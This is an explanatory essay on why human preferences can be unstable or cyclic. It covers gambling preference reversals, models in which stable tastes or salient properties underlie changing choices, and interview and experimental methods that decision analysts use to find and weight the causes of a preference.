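# Splitting unstable human preferences into stable causes and weighing them

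## Unstable and cyclic preferences, and the idea of splitting them into causes

A preference is a comparison between two things, as when someone prefers tea to coffee or one job to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the comparison as always belonging to a person or group, so someone can prefer tea without claiming that it is objectively better. The definition also requires a second item, whereas wanting tea involves only the tea.

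Theories of choice usually assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits such a preference cycle, which many authors call intransitive preferences, because the person prefers another option to whichever one is ranked first. People also have unstable preferences, meaning that they answer the same question differently depending on when or how it is asked.

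One response is to look for the causes of the preferences. A person who wavers between two jobs may still care about pay and free time much the same from week to week. If so, an adviser can ask what causes each preference, treat those causes as stable, weight them and compute a ranking from them. The procedure draws on decision analysis, psychology, economics and philosophy. Whether it works depends largely on whether the causes are more stable than the preferences they produce.

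### Three jobs and a cycle

Suppose someone has three job offers. She scores them from 0 to 100 on pay, free time and interest, giving 0 to the worst offer on each and 100 to the best. Pay, free time and interest are attributes, properties on which options get a score.

| | Pay | Free time | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Job B | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Job C | 0 | 50 | 100 |

She compares the jobs two at a time and picks whichever wins on more attributes. A beats B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and free time, and C beats A on free time and interest. Each choice looks sensible alone, but together they form a cycle, even though she has not changed her mind or misread the table. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give an abstract example of the same pattern, with options that score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0,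 1, 2) and a rule that one option beats another if it scores higher on two of the three criteria.

Preferences can also form a cycle without any counting of wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer of Christmas ornaments who compares three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she likes its red ball better and sees no other difference between them. She prefers box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball. A single attribute decides each comparison, and it is a different attribute each time.

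### Three troubles that look alike

It is easy to run a cycle together with the two kinds of instability, and the remedies differ.

The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Cailloux and Destercke quote, observed in 1969 that people who repeatedly face the same choice between x and y often choose x on some occasions and y on others, even when nothing suggests that their taste has changed. He attributed this to momentary fluctuation. If he was right, an analyst can ask several times and use the more frequent answer.

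Asking people again does not settle what they prefer if their answer depends on the form of the question. In one experiment that Cailloux and Destercke describe, participants compared a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for 750,000 dollars a year with a partial clean-up for 250,000. Of the 104 people who were asked to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. The researchers used that number to infer which of the original programmes each person preferred. In theory the two methods should agree, but by the second method only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

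The job-seeker has neither of these problems. She answers three questions of the same form in one sitting, and her answers still conflict.

Unstable and cyclic preferences can still be mistaken for each other. Someone who consistently prefers A to B to C will give cyclic answers if they slip once and choose C over A. So a cycle observed only once is weak evidence of a cyclic preference.

### Reversals between choices and prices

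The classic evidence on how the form of a question affects preferences comes from gambling. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) used pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, or average payoff per play. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average.

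In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs, and picked the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play. A student with one settled opinion of each bet should ask more for the bet he chose, but 127 of the 173 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mismatch was rare, and 83% of the students never chose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

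The students' ratings suggest that they cared which bet they got. They had marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was as high when the price later contradicted the choice as when the two agreed.

Nothing was at stake in that experiment, so the researchers ran another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The students went through the choices and prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. Six still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so in some pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic released an interview transcript with one student's complete answers for a pair. He chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.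 His answers were about as steady as human answers get, but his prices still ranked the long shot above the bet he chose.

Could plain carelessness explain the whole pattern? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a small model. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that the same true preference lies behind his choice and his prices. He then misreports it with probability r when choosing and with probability s when pricing. The chance that he chooses the safe bet and prices the long shot higher is

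p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

because exactly one of his two answers must be wrong. The other three combinations have similar formulas, and from the observed frequencies one can solve for p. In all three experiments the solution required p(1 − p) to lie between 0.27 and 0.32. That is impossible, since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. The nearest the model can get is p = 0.5, and then mismatches in the two directions should be equally common. In the first experiment 42.5% of all responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and 3.1% showed the opposite mismatch. Random error surely contributed something, but it cannot have produced a gap like that.

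The researchers' second experiment bears most directly on causes, because it found that losses drove people's choices while wins drove their prices. It used 49 pairs of bets, and people named buying prices instead of selling prices, which made reversals less frequent. The amount by which the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's correlated at 0.82 with the number of people who chose the safe bet, but it had no differential effect on prices. The ratio of the two possible wins correlated at 0.55 with the number who priced the long shot higher and at −0.03 with choices. When interviewed, some students mentioned only probabilities to explain their choices and only the amount to win to explain their prices.

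The finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas. In a typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot, according to Slovic's review of this research, *The Construction of Preference*. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the experiments, and designed their own study around them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

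A reversal is not necessarily a cycle. Suppose a man chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 6. If he is indifferent between each bet and its price, his preferences form a cycle: he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and 6 dollars, prefers 6 dollars to 4, and is indifferent between 4 dollars and the safe bet. But he may not be indifferent, because he may have named a price he would not stick to if he had to choose between the bet and the money.

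Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, told these cases apart by adding a sum of cash between the two prices, say 5 dollars, and having people choose between the cash and each bet. If the man takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet, his choices alone form a cycle. If he takes the cash over the long shot, he overpriced the long shot, and if he takes the safe bet over the cash, he underpriced the safe bet. Reversals occurred at the usual rate, between 40 and 50%, and by Slovic's account only 10% of them were cycles. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, so the best-known inconsistency in this literature comes mostly from how the question is asked. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals.

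Tversky and colleagues explain the mismatch by scale compatibility, the idea that people give the money in a bet more weight when setting a price than when choosing, because a price is also an amount of money. In a test Slovic reports, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The effect also occurs without risk. When offered 1,600 dollars in eighteen months or 2,500 dollars in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

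### Made on the spot, or reported with error

Slovic uses an old story about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of people's values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. Values may similarly exist beforehand, like body temperature, and people may report them with some error. The second calls the pitches as they are, and people may know their values directly, like the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, and people may put their values together while they answer. Slovic sides with the third umpire, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. On this view, people have no master list of preferences and build an answer with whatever strategy the question prompts, such as starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, or going by the most important attribute.

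The experiments on bets refute the version of the rival view in which a single stable preference lies behind every answer and only random error disturbs it. They don't rule out a version in which systematic bias also distorts the answers. Someone might have a definite opinion of a bet but consistently overstate its value when asked to price it. The experiments also can't establish which answer is the true one. As Slovic points out, saying that people overprice the long shot only means that the price is higher than their choices imply.

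Some evidence suggests that preferences are partly constructed and partly stable. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to baseline, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon takes this as a sign that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. That seems right, but the preferences also had a baseline to return to.

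A 1979 study described in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) goes further towards the idea of stable parts. Participants judged the social seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes by saying how many times better or worse it was than a standard loss, which was a million dollars for one group and ten thousand for another. The multipliers hardly differed between groups. A death from alcohol averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, and the two groups' averages across all 34 causes correlated at 0.94. Taken literally, the groups disagreed about the money value of every death by a factor of about a hundred, but agreed closely on which deaths were worse and by how much. Gregory and colleagues grant that other explanations are possible, and the averages came from different people. Still, this is the kind of pattern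 one would hope for if some components of a judgement are stable while the overall figure is improvised.

### From preferences to causes, and back to a ranking

A decision analyst helps people choose by breaking a decision into parts. She can work with a client who is unsure, but not with one whose preferences among the available options form a cycle. If he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, his preferences do not guide choice at all. Other people might also be able to exploit him through a series of trades, each of which he welcomes (the money-pump argument). And if his answer depends on whether the analyst asked for a choice or a price, her advice will depend on it too.

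The analyst's goal therefore differs from a forecaster's. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish descriptive models, which aim to reproduce what people do, from normative models, which aim to show how they ought to choose by standards they accept on reflection. Their example is a recruiter who discovers from her own past decisions that she has been biased against applicants from some social group. A model that copied those decisions would be useless to her. Similarly, a ranking computed from causes may contradict some of the answers used to compute it.

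Gregory and colleagues argue that people's judgments of the parts can be more trustworthy than their judgment of the whole, because people who face a complex option simplify it, usually without noticing, and rely on fewer features than they say they do. Most economists at the time held the opposite view, that one could trust people's overall valuations but not the separate values they gave to components. Gregory and colleagues also cite a 1977 review by Robyn Dawes, who found that simple combinations of judged parts accurately predict known wholes. This is a fair case for splitting, but scale compatibility weakens it. If money counts for more in pricing than in choosing, then the weight of a cause can itself change with the form of the question.

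The analyst first finds the causes of the preference. A cause is a feature of the options or the situation that, if changed, would change the preference. It may differ from the reason the person gives to explain or justify the preference. For example, the job-seeker may talk about interesting work but be moved mostly by the salary. The analyst then records the causes as attributes and scores each option on them. The table above shows these scores for the three jobs.

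The next step is to give each attribute a weight, a number that measures how much a move from its worst to its best level matters compared with the same move on the other attributes. Gregory and colleagues recommend frequent checks at this stage. For example, if a client says the full move on one attribute is worth twice the full move on a second, and the second is worth four times a third, the analyst asks separately whether the first is worth eight times the third.

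The ranking is then easy to compute in the additive model, which multiplies each of an option's scores by its weight and adds the results. If all three attributes have a weight of 1, job A gets 170, B gets 160 and C gets 150, so the ranking is A, B, C. If free time counts double, the totals become 170, 260 and 200, and the ranking changes to B, C, A. Neither ranking can contain a cycle, because each job has a single total and the totals can be put in order from highest to lowest.

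Finally, the analyst takes the result back to the client and checks it for cycles. Equal weights reproduce two of the job-seeker's three original answers but rank A above C, where she had preferred C. C beats A by 50 points on free time and 30 on interest but loses by 100 on pay, and she had overlooked the size of that loss because she was counting the criteria on which each job won. She may accept the correction. If she looks at the figures and still prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, her preferences remain cyclic, and no weights in the additive model will reproduce all three answers.

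## Models in which preferences change while their causes stay fixed

An analyst who computes a ranking from causes must assume that something about the client stays fixed while his preferences change. Economists and philosophers have proposed several candidates, including what he wants from the goods he buys, his basic tastes, and his ranking of combinations of properties. Any of these may differ from the reasons he gives.

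### When a cause, a reason and an attribute come apart

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because it promises cheap oil. Suppose he tells voters that the invasion will protect civilians. Cheap oil is the cause of his preference, since he would drop the plan if it would not lower the oil price. Protecting civilians is only a reason he gives, and he would support the invasion without it. Now suppose an adviser believes him and scores every available policy by how many civilians it would protect. That score is an attribute, and it may be accurate, but ranking the policies by it could put a peacekeeping mission first, even though he has no interest in peacekeeping.

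This policy maker knows his motives and hides them. Other people sincerely cite reasons that had no influence on them, so an analyst can't solve the problem by asking people to be honest.

### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

*A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976; first published in 1966) assumed that people want the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. Each good has several characteristics in fixed proportions, so a shopper who buys a breakfast cereal for its fibre also gets its sugar. If the manufacturer doubles the sugar, she may switch brands even though what she wants hasn't changed. *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) linked this idea to the multi-attribute models used in consumer research, which also represent a product as a bundle of properties. But the assumption alone doesn't explain why someone would switch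 between two cereals when neither has changed.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain such changes while assuming that tastes are stable. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their model, a household combines the goods it buys with its own time and skills to produce the things it ultimately wants, such as the enjoyment of music. It maximises a fixed utility function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one of these products. The cost of producing a unit of Z, or its shadow price, can change even if all shop prices stay the same.

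Stigler and Becker's main example is the economist Alfred Marshall's earlier remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In their account, his taste stays the same and his skill at listening grows. Suppose a beginner listens for an hour and gets one unit of enjoyment, and with practice he comes to get two units an hour. Each unit now takes half an hour instead of an hour, so he will want more of them. If he wants three, he will listen for an hour and a half, and an observer will say that he has acquired a taste for music. If he wants only one and a half, he will listen for 45 minutes, less than when he started. His listening time therefore grows with experience only if the number of units he wants rises by a larger proportion than the number he gets per hour.

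Heroin has the opposite effect in the model, because each use reduces the euphoria from later doses. A user whose dose has become half as effective needs 1.6 doses to get 80% of the euphoria one dose used to give him. He can therefore use more heroin while getting less euphoria, again with no change in what he wants.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a change in what buyers believe. Suppose a woman buys jewellery for social prestige and expects a 300-dollar necklace to bring her ten units of it, so each unit costs 30 dollars. If an advertisement convinces her, rightly or wrongly, that the necklace will bring fifteen units, the price per unit falls to 20 dollars, and she may buy it even though her desire for prestige has not changed.

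Someone could explain any change in behaviour this way. The economist can look for a circumstance that changed at the same time and make the household's costs depend on it. If he finds none, he can assume that an unobserved one changed, such as the household's skill at enjoying something. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a critical article that borrows the original title, gives the example of a person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Most people would say that his tastes have changed. One can insist that he has become more skilled at enjoying vanilla, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that he hasn't.

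Stigler and Becker anticipated some of this. They conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and even called it trivial, because it is only advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They wanted readers to judge it by its results. They also thought the objection applied more strongly to their opponents, since anyone who can invoke a change of taste has "endless degrees of freedom", while explanations based on price must at least be consistent with the rule that people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive.

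This is a good defence when someone can measure the changed circumstance separately. A researcher could count the hours a person has listened to music, or test how much a given dose still affects a user, and then check whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. The defence fails when the only evidence of greater skill is the behaviour that the skill is supposed to explain.

### Preferences built from salient properties

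In *Where do preferences come from?*, the decision theorists Dietrich and List (2010) allow even a person's preferences between fully described options to change, because she may attend to different properties of them at different times. For instance, someone who has suffered from gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

Dietrich and List's theory starts from a set of options and a set of properties that each option either has or lacks. At any moment only some of the properties are salient, meaning that the person focuses on them when she forms her preferences. The set of salient properties is her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. Dietrich and List call the salient properties of an option her motivating reasons. These are causes of her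 preferences, and they can include properties she would not cite, since she may not be aware that she is focusing on them.

Her preferences follow from M and the weighing relation by the formula

x ≿ₘ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

The left side means that in state M she likes option x at least as much as option y. The right side replaces each option with its salient properties, and ≥ means that her weighing relation ranks the first combination of properties at least as high as the second.

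In Dietrich and List's example, a person chooses among four cakes, and only two properties can be salient, sweet (S) and healthy (H). Her weighing relation is

{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty combination. She puts a sweet and healthy cake first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. Since either property may or may not be salient, she can be in four states. The table shows what is left of each cake in each state.

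| Salient properties | Sweet, healthy cake | Unsweet, healthy cake | Sweet, unhealthy cake | Unsweet, unhealthy cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | {S, H} | {H} | {S} | ∅ |
| S only | {S} | ∅ | {S} | ∅ |
| H only | {H} | {H} | ∅ | ∅ |
| None | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

When both properties are salient, she ranks the cakes in the order of the columns, from left to right. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the two sweet cakes to the other two and is indifferent within each pair. When only health is salient, she prefers the two healthy cakes to the two unhealthy ones and is again indifferent within each pair. When neither is salient, she is indifferent among all four.

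Suppose a friend offers a woman a choice between a sweet, unhealthy cake and an unsweet, healthy one. She takes the sweet cake if she is thinking only of sweetness, and the healthy one if she is thinking only of health or of both. She uses the same weighing relation every time, although someone who saw only her choices would call her preference unstable.

Dietrich and List show that preferences have this structure whenever they satisfy two axioms:

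- Axiom 1: she is indifferent between two options that have the same salient properties. A person who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white, for example, doesn't care which one she gets.
- Axiom 2: if more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two stays the same. If sweetness becomes salient in addition to health, she still prefers the unsweet, healthy cake to the unsweet, unhealthy one.

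Their theorem also requires that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state that contains only the properties they share. The proof uses this shared state to show that two combinations of properties, A and B, compare the same way wherever they occur. Suppose that in one state option x has the salient properties A and option y has B, while in another state x′ has A and y′ has B. None of these options has any of the properties dropped from its own state when only the shared properties remain salient. By Axiom 2, her preference between x and y therefore stays the same, as does her preference between x′ and y′. In the shared state, x and x′ both have the salient properties A, so by Axiom 1 she is indifferent between them, and likewise between y and y′. She must therefore rank x against y just as she ranks x′ against y′. Since A and B always compare the same way, one can combine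 all such comparisons into a single weighing relation.

The additive model is a special case of the general theory. If health has a weight of 2 and sweetness a weight of 1, the four combinations in the cake example get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which gives the same ranking. The general theory also covers people whose weights don't add up, such as someone who likes sweetness only in unhealthy cakes.

### Why new information is not enough

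Dietrich and List accept that learning explains some changes of preference, but not all. An economist might say that the cake eater's basic preferences are fixed and that she has only learned something new. This account can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth between the same two preferences, because people normally don't unlearn things. It also can't easily explain why a man fighting an alcohol addiction refuses to enter a bar, since he already knows what wine tastes like. He stays outside because he expects that the wine's tempting properties would become salient inside and reverse his present preference for not drinking.

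If an analyst's client already knows the facts but keeps changing his mind because he attends to different ones on different days, more facts won't settle his preferences. The analyst might do better to show him the full list of properties each time.

### Orderly preferences from a disorderly ranking

A person can have orderly preferences in every state without having an orderly weighing relation, as Dietrich and List note in their Remark 1. Her preferences are orderly if, within each state, the weighing relation ranks the combinations that the available options have in that state completely and without cycles. Other combinations may never occur together in the same state, and a cycle among them would not show up in her preferences.

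Dietrich and List illustrate this with three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Suppose a buyer has the following preferences:

| Salient properties | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Speed and size | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid |
| Size and environment | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle |
| Speed and environment | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer |
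| All three | all equal |

Her preferences form a consistent ranking in each row, and also when only one property is salient, or none, but her weighing relation contains a cycle. The last two cars in each of the first three rows show this. In the first row, speed and size are salient. Of these, the Beetle has only speed and the Hybrid has only size, and she prefers the Beetle, so she ranks speed above size. By the same reasoning, the second row shows that she ranks size above environmental friendliness, and the third shows that she ranks environmental friendliness above speed.

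The cycle does not show up in her preferences because every car has exactly two of the properties. Suppose the dealer also had a Ferrari that is only fast, an old van that is only big and a small Prius that is only environmentally friendly. With all three properties salient, she would have to compare these cars in a single state, and her preferences would be cyclic unless she ranked the three properties consistently. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if every possible combination of properties has an option with exactly those properties, orderly preferences guarantee an orderly weighing relation.

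An analyst who sees a consistent ranking can't conclude that the causes behind it are consistent. New options or a shift of attention between comparisons may expose a conflict among them. She can look for such conflicts in advance by asking about imaginary options that each isolate one property.

### What would count against the theory

Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then whether a dinner comes with Bordeaux wine becomes salient to him, which puts him in a more sophisticated mood, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so by the axiom his preference should not have changed. They reply that another property the vegan restaurant has, sophisticated food, must have become salient along with the wine. They may well be right, but a defender of the axiom could answer any counterexample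 in the same way.

Dietrich and List's model raises the same worry as stable tastes. They treat properties with different descriptions as different even when exactly the same options have them. An analyst could therefore give every situation its own separate list of properties, add whatever weighing relation fits, and reproduce any answers.

They reply that a researcher can make the theory testable by adding hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable situations bring about which state, and what the weighing relation is. Together, these hypotheses imply what the person will prefer in every situation. Even one of them can have testable consequences. If at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations, so nobody could strictly rank nine options in one situation. If every situation brings about the same state, her preferences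 can't vary with the situation. And if the weighing relation is separable, meaning that properties contribute independently, then adding the same property to two options can't reverse her preference between them while the same properties stay salient.

When a prediction fails, a researcher can still blame the added hypothesis instead of the theory. Dietrich and List rightly point out that scientists in other fields face the same choice. This answers the charge that no observation could ever bear on the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is correct, and they leave a detailed empirical comparison with rival theories to others. A serious test would fix the list of properties and the weighing relation from a person's answers in some situations, and then predict her answers in new ones. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, argue that their framework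 can support such predictions, because properties can recur in new combinations.

### Coffee cups

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, likes the general approach, which he regards as a more flexible version of the multi-attribute models that decision analysts already use. But he complains that it gives no informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose you prefer a cup of coffee to a cup of peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to be in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. One could say that the colour of the cup is the only salient property. This would correctly predict that you choose the coffee, even though the colour is not a reason for your choice.

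Dietrich and List deliberately leave salience undefined and consider it a question for psychology. Their philosophical paper sketches three possible accounts of when a property starts to motivate someone, without choosing between them. It might do so when she can distinguish the options that have it from those that don't, when she vividly grasps what it would be like, as she might after a personal report of war, or when she actively pays attention to it. Schwarz suggests that one could define the salient properties as those that are reasons for the person's preferences. But then we couldn't explain reasons in terms of salience, and it would be unclear how attention is involved.

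An analyst who only wants to find causes can test a proposed cause without a general theory of salience. In the coffee case, she can swap the cups. If you still take the coffee when it comes in the blue cup, the colour didn't cause your preference. This test doesn't help her predict which properties will be salient to a client next week. For that, she would need the psychology that Dietrich and List leave out.

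### Rain, umbrellas and what people value

Schwarz's other main criticism concerns reasons that don't describe anything the person values. If you are carrying an umbrella, the fact that it is raining is a good reason to do so. It is also a cause of your preference, since you would leave the umbrella at home in dry weather. But you don't care about rain for its own sake. A full description of either option includes the rain. With the umbrella, your arm is slightly uncomfortable, but you stay warm and dry. Without it, your hands are free, but you get wet and cold. Carrying the umbrella is better because you stay warm and dry, and the rain matters only because it affects whether you do.

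Schwarz concludes that the word "reason" covers both the things a person values and the facts that make an option likely to bring them about, and that Dietrich and List model only the first. He is right about the word, but their theory can also account for the rain. In an extension to uncertain outcomes, Dietrich and List give each combination of properties a numerical weight. The person then ranks her options by the average weight she can expect given the probabilities, one of which represents the rain.

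For example, suppose staying dry is worth 10 points to you and having your hands free is worth 3. If you take an umbrella, you are sure to stay dry, so you get 10 points. If you leave it at home, you get 3 points plus 10 times the chance of no rain. When the chance of rain is 80%, leaving it gets you 5 points, so taking the umbrella is better. When the chance is 10%, leaving it gets you 12 points, so leaving it is better. Your preference changes when the chance of rain passes 30%, but your weights stay the same.

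The practical rule is to keep beliefs about consequences apart from what the person values. Otherwise, an analyst may count the same thing twice. For example, with a 20% chance of rain, going without the umbrella gets 11 points and taking it gets 10. If the analyst then adds 5 points to taking the umbrella for a further attribute, "protects against rain", it leads by 15 to 11, although staying dry was already in the calculation. To avoid this mistake, the analyst can ask whether the person would still want the umbrella if they were certain to stay dry without it. If not, its protection against rain is only a means to staying dry and shouldn't have a weight of its own.

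The rule also helps with unstable preferences, since a client may change his mind because his beliefs have changed or because his values have. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* separates these possibilities formally. In two of its three models, a person's fundamental desires stay fixed, and her preferences change only because she gets new information or because her prior beliefs change as well. An analyst should revise the scores or probabilities for such changes but keep the weights the same. Suppose the job-seeker from the earlier example learns that the employer offering job A is in financial trouble. With equal weights, job A was 10 points ahead of job B. If the news lowers job A's score for pay by 20 points, job B takes the lead, although pay matters to her as much as before.

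Taken strictly, the rule would also exclude pay, because people mostly want money for what it buys. The analyst can keep pay as an attribute if a dollar buys about the same whichever job the client takes and no other attribute counts what she would spend it on. If job A is in a much more expensive city, the analyst should score the jobs on what is left after rent.

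## How to find out what causes a person's preferences

An analyst can look for the causes of a preference by asking the person about them, or by changing the options and seeing whether the choice changes. Asking first makes sense because people can name causes that the analyst would not have thought to test.

### Asking why, and asking again

Market researchers often use laddering, an interview technique that Dennis Hinkle introduced in a 1965 psychology dissertation. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) describes the procedure. The interviewer gets someone to name a property that distinguishes the options, asks why it matters, and keeps asking why each answer matters until the person has nothing more to say. The answers tend to move from attributes of a product to the consequences of using it, and then to personal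 values such as security.

The job-seeker from earlier gave job B the highest score for free time. The analyst asks, "Why does free time matter to you?" She answers, "I could collect my daughter from school." When the analyst asks why that matters, she says, "She's seven, and I hardly see her during the week." The analyst asks why once more, and she is puzzled, because she just wants to be with her daughter.

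These answers change the analysis. Suppose most of B's free time falls on weekday mornings, when her daughter is at school, while job C finishes at three. The analyst replaces free time with time with her daughter, on which C scores 100 and A and B score 0. With equal weights, the totals for A, B and C change from 170, 160 and 150 to 170, 60 and 200, so C now comes first. Her cycle also disappears, because even if she only counts how many attributes each job wins on, C beats both A and B, and A beats B. Her cycle depended on a badly described cause, though not every cycle does.

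The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, would call free time a means objective here and time with her daughter a fundamental objective, which she cares about for its own sake. In his oil pipeline example, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which protects lives and the environment. Only the fundamental objectives belong in the evaluation, as in the umbrella example. In another example, from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, people who draft air pollution standards usually focus on the concentration of each pollutant, but the public may care about health, visibility and jobs.

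The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. Some people study only to get a pay rise, while others enjoy knowing things.

An interviewer can also climb the ladder too far. If the job-seeker kept answering, she might eventually say "happiness", and scoring each job on how happy it would make her is hardly easier than judging the jobs as a whole. The ladder should stop at something that matters in itself for this decision and that the analyst can still score.

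*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four useful questions to ask about an objective, taken from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. Asking why an objective is important leads towards ends, and asking how to achieve it leads back to means. The other two questions are what the person means by the objective and what more general objective it belongs to. If the job-seeker says she wants interesting work, asking what she means may reveal that she wants to learn new skills or have lively colleagues, and the jobs might score quite differently on those two objectives.

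### Two alike and one different

Someone who can't say what matters to her may still be able to say how the options differ. Hinkle's teacher George Kelly used this in his repertory grid, an interview method for finding the distinctions people use to make sense of the world. The interviewer presents three things and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The job-seeker might say that she would work in a team in jobs A and C but alone in job B. The interviewer then asks whether she prefers working in a team or alone, and why, and can continue with a ladder. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues illustrate this with three colleges, two academic and one business-oriented. Someone who prefers the academic ones because they train researchers might end up talking about leaving a legacy to society.

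The comparison brings out attributes missing from the original table, such as teamwork. But she may notice differences that don't matter to her, so the interviewer also has to ask about preference. She is also unlikely to mention anything the three jobs have in common. If all three are in the same city, location won't come up, even though it would matter if she got an offer elsewhere.

People often get stuck in these interviews, and the interviewer can then ask what they would miss if the product lacked a property, why they would not choose another option, or how someone they know might feel. But repeated questions encourage people to produce arguments that justify their behaviour. Grunert and Grunert, cited by Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues, warned that people who know little about a product may invent new associations just to satisfy the interviewer. Phillips and Reynolds (2009) concluded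 in *A hard look at hard laddering* that both "soft" laddering, which uses an open interview, and the more structured "hard" laddering still needed validation.

### Changing the options

Even when the questions are good, a person can be wrong about what causes her preferences. When she names a feature as a cause, she is in effect predicting what she would choose if that feature were different. Her past choices may not reveal the cause either. If every job she ever took was both well paid and interesting, the analyst can't tell from those choices which feature attracted her. To find out, the analyst has to change one feature and keep the other the same. If her choice changes, and changes again when the analyst repeats the comparison, that feature is a cause.

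If she still chooses the job after a small pay cut, the result is harder to interpret, because pay may matter to her but not enough to change that choice. She may also assume that changing one attribute changes others, for instance that a much higher salary means longer hours. The analyst should try larger changes and tell her that everything else stays the same.

Changing one attribute at a time has another problem. Suppose the analyst describes eight imaginary jobs, covering every combination of good or poor pay, interesting or dull work, and an early or late finish (a factorial design). The person then says whether she would accept each job.

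| | Dull work, late finish | Dull work, early finish | Interesting work, late finish | Interesting work, early finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pay | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Poor pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the analyst had started with the best job and made one attribute worse at a time, the person would have refused only the job with worse pay, and pay would have looked like the only cause. In the full table, four pairs of jobs differ only in finishing time, and her answer changes in the pair with good pay and dull work. Interesting work also changes her answer when the pay is good and the finish is late. Either an early finish or interesting work is enough to make a well-paid job acceptable, so removing just one of them from the best job makes no difference. Her answers even fit an additive model, in which good pay is worth 2 points, an early finish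 and interesting work are worth 1 each, and she accepts any job with at least 3.

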